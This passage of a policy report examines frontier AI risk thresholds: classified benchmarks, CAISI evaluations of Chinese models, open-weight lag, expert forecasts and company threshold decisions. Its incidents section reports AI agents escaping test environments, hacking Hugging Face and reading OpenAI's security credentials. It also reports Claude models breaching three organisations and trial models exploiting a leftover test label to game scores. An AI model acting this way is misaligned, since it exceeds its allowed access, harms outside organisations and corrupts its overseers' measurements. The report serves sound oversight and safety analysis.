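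Secrecy may also have spread to work that was previously public. On 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House's science policy director about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, names Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI and UK AISI still released their assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. If the reports are accurate, the public would learn more about the abilities of foreign systems than about the American systems it mostly uses.

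### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts that the benchmark should be classified but objects to who controls it. It argues that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the standard is flawed, the official best placed to notice is the one who approved it, and no outsider has the access needed to catch the mistake.

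The Director may have less control over individual decisions than the Federation fears. Section 3 of the order clearly leaves the threshold determination to the Director, but it says that developers will engage "the Federal Government" to find out whether a particular model is covered. Axios's sources said that various officials, not a single office, would carry out the review. But several officials applying one secret standard would not provide an outside check on whether the standard was good.

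The Federation proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Because their outside work is restricted, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme through which outside assessors check cloud services before the government uses them.

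The Federation concedes that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities. Time may be harder to find than money, because a ten-day assessment would use a third of the longest access period the order allows, unless the assessors worked alongside the NSA. They could avoid most of this delay by checking the benchmark in advance and then examining only borderline models.

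These centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and pays for much of their work. A laboratory might readily report a faulty scoring program but hesitate to tell its main customer that the threshold was wrong. The Federation treats the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. Those relationships do help the centres gain access quickly, but they also make this kind of disagreement less likely. Cleared staff working for Congress could provide a more independent check if they had technical help.

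An assessor's report would also be classified, so the public would still have to trust people it could not question. The government could reduce this problem by publishing whether the assessors agreed with its decision, how many models they had examined and when officials had last revised the benchmark. This would carry little risk because none of these facts would reveal a test task.

The Federation's other proposal, which needs no access to secrets, is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions the partners perform. A hospital network or an electricity company could then see whether it qualified for early access to a model that might find flaws in its systems. The government is withholding the names of existing partners partly because they come from developers' confidential customer lists, but it could publish the criteria without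 revealing who has met them.

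## Watching released models: foreign systems, incidents and misuse

Pre-release testing covers only the models that developers hand over. The companies with CAISI testing agreements are all American, so the center usually gets access to a Chinese model at about the same time as the public. Released models also meet conditions that testers can't easily reproduce, such as customers with criminal plans and companies with working security teams. Officials can learn a good deal from how released models are used, but only if someone notices and reports an incident, and by then it is too late to prevent it.

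### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The White House told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese frontier models. The first report, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found the widest performance gap in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

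Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI. It scored 40% on one set of hacking puzzles, the same as DeepSeek's V3.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On graduate-level science questions, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 were only about three points apart, so a single figure for how far China is behind would have hidden how much the gap varied by subject.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, shows how much results depend on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them used non-public tasks. On one of these, which required models to rewrite programs in a different programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the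 public mathematics and science tests, V4 was never more than about six points behind.

CAISI also combined all the results on a scale like the one it later used for Kimi K3. V4 scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 about 1,260. This difference means that GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving. The hacking result (32% for V4 and 71% for GPT-5.5) is weaker evidence, because CAISI estimated V4's score from only part of the test.

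In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Overall, it matched an American model released six months earlier, and in hacking it matched one released four months earlier. It refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no malicious purpose.

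GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The test measured willingness and detail, not accuracy, so a model that gave long, wrong answers would look dangerous. The test could also understate the risk, because CAISI left the model's refusal training in place, and anyone running GLM-5.2 on their own computers can remove it.

The capability tests in the reports on V4, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 cover hacking, programming, mathematics, general science and, for V4, abstract reasoning. None covers weapons-related biology or chemistry. CAISI may have unpublished results, but the public has an official estimate of how far these models trail at hacking and nothing comparable for biological weapons.

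The reports also serve a commercial purpose. Commerce Secretary Lutnick greeted the first one by saying that "American AI dominates", and that report covered the models' cost, popularity and repetition of Chinese government positions alongside their abilities. Popularity matters little for misuse because an attacker needs only one copy, so it is little reassurance that Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 did. An evaluator with an interest in finding its rivals behind deserves some suspicion, so it helps that UK AISI used its own hacking puzzles to test GLM-5.2 and also found it four months behind.

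### How far behind open-weight models are

Several outside groups have made their own estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects that research group's findings since 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes from an organisation that campaigns for open software. The most recent estimate is by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compares | Months behind |
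|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May | General ability, average since January | 4 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | September | Length of task completed | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December | General ability | 3 |

Some of the spread in estimates comes from differences between tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers of open models may be training on public questions or aiming at the skills that public tests reward. Either would make public tests understate the gap.

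The gap also depends on the type of task. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short puzzles but nearly seven months behind on a simulated company network. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than puzzles. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller.

The lag also changes from week to week. Raschka counts the days from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as well to the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

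Kimi K3.1 Pro does better still on another index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points in October, ahead of GPT-6 Astra on 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives the newest estimate of the gap in hacking, but it is based on GLM-5.3 and predates the release of Kimi's weights, so the gap may have narrowed since.

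### What the lag does to a threshold

Suppose that in January officials find that a closed model exceeds a cyber threshold, and its developer responds with strict account checks and filters. If open models are six months behind, anyone can download a model of similar ability in July and run it without those safeguards. The threshold has then delayed wide access to the capability by six months. It can't delay access longer unless it also applies to open models before release, and the American testing framework reportedly excludes them.

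AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have something similar. The estimates above all count from public release, so defenders get longer if a developer gives them the model earlier. If a developer shared its model with hospitals and electricity companies two months before release, a six-month lag would give them eight months to prepare.

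A steady lag in months can go with a widening gap in ability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every D months and open models are L months behind, the best closed model can complete tasks longer by a factor of:

R = 2^(L/D)

Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months and doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models put closed models ahead of open ones by a factor of 1.74. For hacking, Epoch AI's lag of about 6.5 months and AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months give a factor of about 2.6, though this mixes two organisations' measurements. The larger factor is not in itself reassuring, because an open model crosses a fixed threshold one lag after the first closed model does, however far ahead the closed models have moved by then.

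A lower price can also bring a capability within reach of more attackers. AISI estimates that a full run on its simulated network costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, about a seventieth of the price with Claude Opus 4.6. V4 doesn't get as far into the network. Repeated attempts won't help with a step it can never complete, but if it succeeds occasionally, an attacker can afford to keep trying.

All of this is about hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. The same lag would probably allow less preparation in biology. A company can install a software update in an afternoon, whereas a government facing a new biological danger might need years to develop vaccines, stockpile equipment and get DNA suppliers to screen orders.

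### Incidents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

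The campaign showed that a publicly available model could carry out long stretches of a real attack despite its safeguards. It provides little evidence about uplift, because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the same group would have breached without Claude. It also provides little evidence about novices, because these attackers had state backing. The estimate of 80% to 90% comes from Anthropic, the only company with the conversation records, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

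In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed a different kind of incident, in which models broke into real organisations during the companies' own tests. Hugging Face, the victim of the first incident, reported that an AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) relayed OpenAI's later finding that the incident had affected more outside organisations than the company first reported.

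OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

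This is the strongest public evidence that models can attack a real company. Unlike the simulated networks, Hugging Face had defenders and no planted route in. It noticed the intrusion only after the agents had got far into its systems.

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber tests and found that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the incidents to between April and July, so the earliest came to light about three months after it happened. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing.

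Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence of capability than OpenAI's. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked three companies during security tests* explains that a mistake had left the models connected to the internet, while OpenAI's agent found and exploited a flaw to get out. One of the companies had the same name as a fictional target. Still, Anthropic's models got into real systems, and two of the companies noticed nothing, which suggests that a practice network without defenders is a fair imitation of many real networks.

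A newer, unreleased Claude model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. Anthropic called this encouraging but not conclusive. A government measuring misuse would be mistaken to treat stopping as a lack of ability, because a person who wanted the attack to continue might have found a way to make the model carry on.

### Counting software flaws

Governments can also look for AI's effects in existing statistics, such as the number of software flaws recorded each year. Suppose AI helps people find more flaws, and the yearly total rises from 50,000 to 100,000. If attackers still exploit 1% of them, the number of exploited flaws rises from 500 to 1,000.

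Models can become much better at finding flaws without a matching rise in harm. Attackers would be known to have used only 1% of the flaws on the list, and many would be there because somebody reported them so that the developer could fix them. A government that watched only the total might mistakenly conclude that models' skill at finding flaws had doubled the danger.

The steady percentage would be less reassuring than it looks, because the number of exploited flaws in this example also doubles, from 500 to 1,000. An early count could also be too low, since attackers may exploit a flaw long after somebody records it, and victims may discover an attack late. Neither the percentage nor the count measures damage, because one exploited flaw might affect a single company or half the hospitals in a country.

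Publishing a security fix can also help attackers exploit the flaw before users install the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes, but users had not yet received the updates. To judge harm from statistics like these, officials would need to know how long each flaw stayed open after its discovery and how many machines it left exposed.

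### What nobody reports

Much of this evidence is public because a company chose to publish it. The EU and California require some developers to report serious incidents to officials, but an intrusion that injures nobody may fall outside the legal definitions, and the public may never see the reports. A company that discloses an incident also decides how much to say. OpenAI published its findings on the Hugging Face intrusion alongside reports by two independent research firms, but *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) identifies matters that OpenAI still had not disclosed.

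Companies that look hardest for misuse will appear to have the most of it. Anthropic has more reported incidents than many competitors partly because it searched its records and published what it found. If officials treated the number of disclosures as a measure of danger, they would discourage other companies from looking.

Open-weight models remove much of this evidence. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service. A group running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own computers would leave no records with Moonshot, and only its victims could discover the attack. Two of the three organisations that Claude breached did not discover the breach. As open models improve, more attackers will be able to avoid the companies that have been reporting misuse, so a fall in reported cases could mean that attackers had switched to open models.

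Open-weight models help some defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July intrusion. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. The critic seems right about hospitals, though a company with Hugging Face's engineers may keep up.

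Biological misuse would be even harder to observe. A hacked company has logs it can examine later, but someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen and then fails in a private laboratory may leave no trace that anyone will ever examine. If the attempt succeeds, the first sign may be sick people, days or weeks after the pathogen is released, and doctors may at first mistake the outbreak for a natural one. Investigators might never learn whether a model had helped.

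An absence of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. Suppose there are three serious attempts at misuse a year, and each has a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them is 0.9³, or about 73%, so officials would probably see no reports whether or not anyone had attempted misuse. If each attempt had a 90% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be only 0.1%, and a year without reports would be strong evidence of safety.

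Governments could learn more from an absence of reported incidents if they raised the chance of detecting one, or at least found out what that chance is. Anthropic searched its own test records and encouraged other laboratories to do the same. A regulator could require companies to run such searches on a fixed schedule, cover customers' use as well as internal tests, and publish how much they searched even when they found nothing.

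## Expert forecasts and numerical estimates of risk

No test shows how many attacks or deaths will follow from a given score, and too few past incidents are on record to estimate those numbers. A government that wants a figure for expected harm therefore has to ask experts for their judgment. The nuclear power industry has long used this method, called *expert elicitation*, where accident data are scarce.

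Researchers often use a *Delphi* study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Answering alone first makes it harder for one confident person to sway the others. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how researchers can then start from the experts' estimates and update them as new test results arrive. It also warns that experts may overestimate a danger because of a recent, widely reported failure.

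Both the choice of experts and the wording of the question affect forecasts and risk estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, mostly had them rate only the risks they said they knew about. This reduces uninformed guessing, but people who choose to study a risk may be the most worried about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey in which two ways of asking when AI could do people's jobs produced median dates more than 69 years apart.

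### A forecast of biological risk

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released the largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

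Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. If those rates held every year, such an epidemic would be expected about once every 330 years at the lower rate and once every 67 years at the higher rate. The difference is at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

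Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top team until after 2030. But when the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3, they found it had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute says AI had probably also reached another capability in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

The yearly risk is not necessarily 1.5% now. Experts asked to imagine that AI had matched the virologists by early 2026 might reasonably have inferred that AI was also improving quickly at many other things, and included the danger from those abilities in the 1.5%. The early result might also mean that the test was easier for a model than the experts had assumed, and so a weaker sign of danger. But a panel that was wrong about the technology by five years or more could also have underestimated the risk.

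The institute also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if the law also required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, and frontier models were required to stay closed and have protections against jailbreaks. The requirement for closed models looks much less achievable now, because anyone can download open-weight models that outscore individual experts on the same virology test.

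### Checking the forecasters

Nobody can tell from the events of 2028 whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the better estimate, because under both, a year without such an epidemic is by far the most likely outcome. But researchers can check forecasts of events that happen sooner. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial before they were known.

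The 17 virologists were the least accurate. Their median forecast was that 30% of novices would complete the core tasks without a model and 40% with one; the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The 30 superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, and the 30 biosecurity experts fell in between. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of virology. Experienced virologists may forget how hard the work is for a beginner.

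The two panels erred in opposite directions. The first expected models to take much longer than they did to reach a high test score, while the second expected models to help novices in the laboratory much more than they did.

The second panel also estimated the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. This time the definition included accidents as well as deliberate releases, and outbreaks causing $1 trillion in economic damage as well as those causing 100,000 deaths. The median was again 0.3%, even though o3 had matched the virologists by the time of the forecast. The panel had a largely different mix of specialists, so its estimate isn't a direct test of the earlier 1.5%, but it is a reason not to read that figure as the current risk.

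The forecasters disagreed widely. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a difference of at least 200-fold. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range narrowed. But the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have changed their estimates to be closer to the group's rather than because of the results.

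Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a more worrying trial result would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If 25% of novices succeeded with newer models and 5% without, the median forecast would roughly double, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Governments could use this to roughly convert a trial result into harm, though the conversion rests entirely on the forecasters' judgement. The forecasters expected that if Active Site repeated the trial, 7% of people with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

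### A numerical model of cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, researchers have broken the question into smaller parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method, and a companion paper applies it to nine kinds of attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. The general method comes from researchers at SaferAI, and specialists from other organisations joined them for the companion paper. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

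Expected yearly damage = A × F × P × D

This is the expected-harm formula that Anterola and colleagues use, with the number of attempts split into the number of attackers (A) and the attempts each makes in a year (F). P is again the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success. An attack succeeds only if all of its steps do, so P is the product of the chances of completing each step, given success at the one before.

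The researchers first estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. The companion paper, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, publishes its working for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. It assumes that about 700 criminal groups and individuals rent ransomware from larger gangs. Of these, it takes 200 to be organised groups of about ten people. It then assumes that 40% of the groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those use the kind of extortion in the model, and that 29% of what remains get in by the route in the model:

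200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9

The paper rounds this to ten. Its low estimate is one group and its high estimate is 40, based on less and more generous assumptions about the same shares.

The paper calculates the number of attempts per year in three ways. This gives estimates of 150 based on a group's available working time, 350 based on the record of past successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep the group together. The researchers chose 200 because they trust the first calculation most.

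| Without help from AI | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

The paper's most likely values give 2,000 attempts a year. Its most likely chances of success at the nine uncertain technical steps range from 50% to 90%. Multiplying these gives each attempt about a 6% chance of success, or roughly 130 successful attacks a year. The expected loss is the number of successful attacks times the damage from each.

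The paper shows its working, so the weak points are easy to find. It estimates that about 80 ransomware gangs were active, but it counts the customers of only eight of them. It also assumes that 10% of attacks succeed, which gives the figure of 350 attempts. If 6% succeeded, the same calculation would give more than 500, which is above the top of the paper's range.

The researchers combine the inputs with a *Monte Carlo* simulation, because multiplying all the low values together, or all the high ones, would exaggerate the uncertainty. The inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. In the simulation, a computer draws a value for each input from one expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts. Officials can use the resulting spread of possible losses to find the chance that damage will exceed a given amount.

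### How a benchmark score changes the estimate

To add AI to the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine agreed. The experts re-estimated the inputs, assuming that attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task and every easier one. With ten inputs and five levels of difficulty, each expert was asked for as many as 50 estimates in each of two rounds. When a new AI model comes out, its benchmark score determines which set of estimates to use, so nobody has to reconvene the panel.

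The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing a step. Some thought that AI would draw new groups into ransomware. Others replied that the main obstacle for a newcomer is being accepted by an established gang, which a model can't help with much. The disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

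Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware attacks. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of specialist. They also did this for ransomware, to compare the model's estimates with those of the human panel. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same is true of the other eight kinds of attack, the model's estimates for them could be far too low.

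In the simulated specialists' estimates, the models of that time raised the estimated risk for seven of the nine kinds of attack but, strangely, lowered it for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to a flaw in the estimates, which often had narrower ranges than the baseline. Cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average even if the best guess stays the same. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

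The benchmarks are also out of date. When the researchers ran the simulations in October 2025, the best model they considered solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks they used. By July 2026, the top score was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues, who excluded Cybench from their own model for that reason. The estimates only go up to a model that can solve every task, so they can't distinguish between models close to that point.

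### When the inputs decide the answer

These methods allow a government to set a threshold in terms of harm. American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours. An AI rule could limit the chance that a model causes more than a given amount of additional damage in a year. Whether such a rule would work depends on how much the risk estimate changes when its inputs change.

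Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in cyber harm a year. The amount varies widely with the assumptions, but it stays far above the $1 billion they use as a reference under two more optimistic ones. If cybercrime costs the world only $100 billion a year, the bottom of their range, public access would add about $14 billion. If defenders' own use of AI cancelled all the added harm from ordinary crime such as phishing, about $18 billion of the central estimate would remain.

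If the developer restricts access to vetted customers, the result depends much more on which estimate of cybercrime's cost is used. To keep the added harm below $1 billion on the central estimate, the restrictions would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. The limit is about 0.7% at the top of the range, where cybercrime costs $1 trillion, and about 7% at the bottom. A company that cut harmful use to 1% would therefore stay below $1 billion on the central estimate but exceed it on the high one. Nobody has published measurements of customer checks and filters that are precise enough to show whether a company would meet these limits.

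Both cyber models also leave out most of what defenders would do in response, and the SaferAI model assumes that attackers can make full use of the AI despite its safeguards. These assumptions tend to make the estimated harm too high. Other omissions tend to make it too low. For instance, neither model can include a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, and experts find it hard to judge how much a very rare but enormous loss should add to the average.

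Past biological attacks are too few and too varied for forecasters to use them to correct a bad estimate. As part of a project under the EU's AI Act, a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on estimates for each stage of a biological attack, but its experts will still have to imagine attacks that have never happened. SaferAI is responsible for the risk models.

### The guesses in other thresholds

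Supporters of numerical models reply that a threshold without numbers depends on the same guesses. A company that promises to act when its model gives "significant" help to novices must have some view of how many novices would try, how many would succeed and how much harm they would do, or it would have no reason to put the threshold there. Anterola and colleagues describe their calculation as making explicit what existing thresholds imply. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction of a tenfold rise in damage can be checked against the next year's losses, while a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to prove wrong.

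This is a good reply for cybercrime, which produces new losses every year. It is weaker for biological weapons, where a bad number could go uncorrected for decades. Officials might also trust that number more than a vague word because it looks like a measurement. A developer could also choose inputs that put its model just below the risk threshold, so someone independent would need to set or check those inputs.

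A government could still use such rough estimates by requiring developers to publish every input with its range. If the harm exceeds the limit across the whole range, as it does for public access in the cyber estimate, officials can act without waiting for a better figure. If the result depends on one input, such as how many criminals get past customer checks, officials know to measure that input next.

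## How companies and governments have decided that a threshold was crossed

AI companies have had to decide whether each strong new model has crossed a threshold without waiting for better estimates of risk, often after only a few weeks of tests. In several of the best-known cases, the company added safeguards because it could no longer show that its model was safe, even though it had not been able to show that the model was dangerous.

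| Model | Threshold | Company's conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic, CBRN help for people with basic training | Could not rule it out | Stronger biological safeguards and security |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, summer 2025 | OpenAI, High in biology | No definitive evidence | Treated both as High and added safeguards |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Google, CBRN and cyber | Below the critical levels, but past the cyber alert threshold | Released it as below the critical levels |
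| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI, High in cyber | No definitive evidence | Treated it as High and added safeguards |
| Mythos 5 and 5.1, June and September 2026 | Anthropic, novel weapons | Below, with some uncertainty | Kept biology safeguards on the public version |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | OpenAI, Critical in cyber | Could not rule it out, then confirmed it | Paused some work and limited access |

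### Biology in 2025

Anthropic started preparing for the May 2025 decision before it had a test result. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was well below the threshold but had improved on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to protect its next leading model even if it had not yet established that the model needed protection.

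That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks. Some outside red-teamers also said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stronger protections without having determined whether it crossed the threshold. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, was not close to the threshold.

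The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, like the one Anthropic later announced for nuclear subjects, which blocked a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic also paid people who reported ways around the classifiers, exempted some vetted users from them, and made the model's parameters harder to steal. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

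Anthropic said that it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them, but it never got clear results. By February 2026, it was describing a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported didn't resolve the question either.

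Anthropic has since become more definite. In June 2026 it said it was treating Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons, and in September it judged that Mythos 5.1 had this ability. Mythos 5.1 is a much stronger model than Opus 4, so the later finding doesn't show that the precaution was necessary for Opus 4.

OpenAI reasoned similarly when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August. It treated both as High capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that either could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

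Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro that November, finding that the model gave accurate and sometimes usable CBRN information, but generally not the complete or novel detail that would significantly help an attacker with low or medium resources. In cyber, the model had passed the alert threshold but not the critical level, so outsiders had to trust the company's judgement of how far below that level it was.

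### From doubt to a finding in cyber

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber. OpenAI again acted without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI likewise concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

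By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench was hard to trust. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then succeeded by recalling a different one that was already public. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. During that test the model found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate expert-led work, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

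OpenAI then declared that Astra had reached Critical and released it two days later, limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company had gone from doubt to this finding in less than four weeks, which was possible because testers can measure cyber ability directly.

### Biology in the latest system cards

OpenAI did not place Astra at Critical in biology. It compared the model with provisional thresholds on four prediction tasks based on laboratory data.

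| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | Provisional Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of gene-therapy virus variants | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Interactions between viruses and host cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 12.6 | 9.4 |

OpenAI set the last three thresholds with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts. It says they were difficult to set and expects to change both the thresholds and the methods. Astra scored below all four thresholds, but nobody knows how much closer a model scoring 0.60 would bring someone to having a weapon. Numerical thresholds make the decision easier to check, but linking them to real danger still depends on expert judgement.

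OpenAI also retired two earlier tests. In one, some trial versions of the model had used a label left in the testing software to work out how many correct answers to expect. The company published Astra's results on both tests before dropping them. Astra was below the old thresholds too, so changing the tests didn't change the outcome.

In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. The independent *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the assessment depended on tests that need a lot of human work. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May, before either model came out. Tests that rely on experts may be more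 realistic, but outsiders can't easily repeat them.

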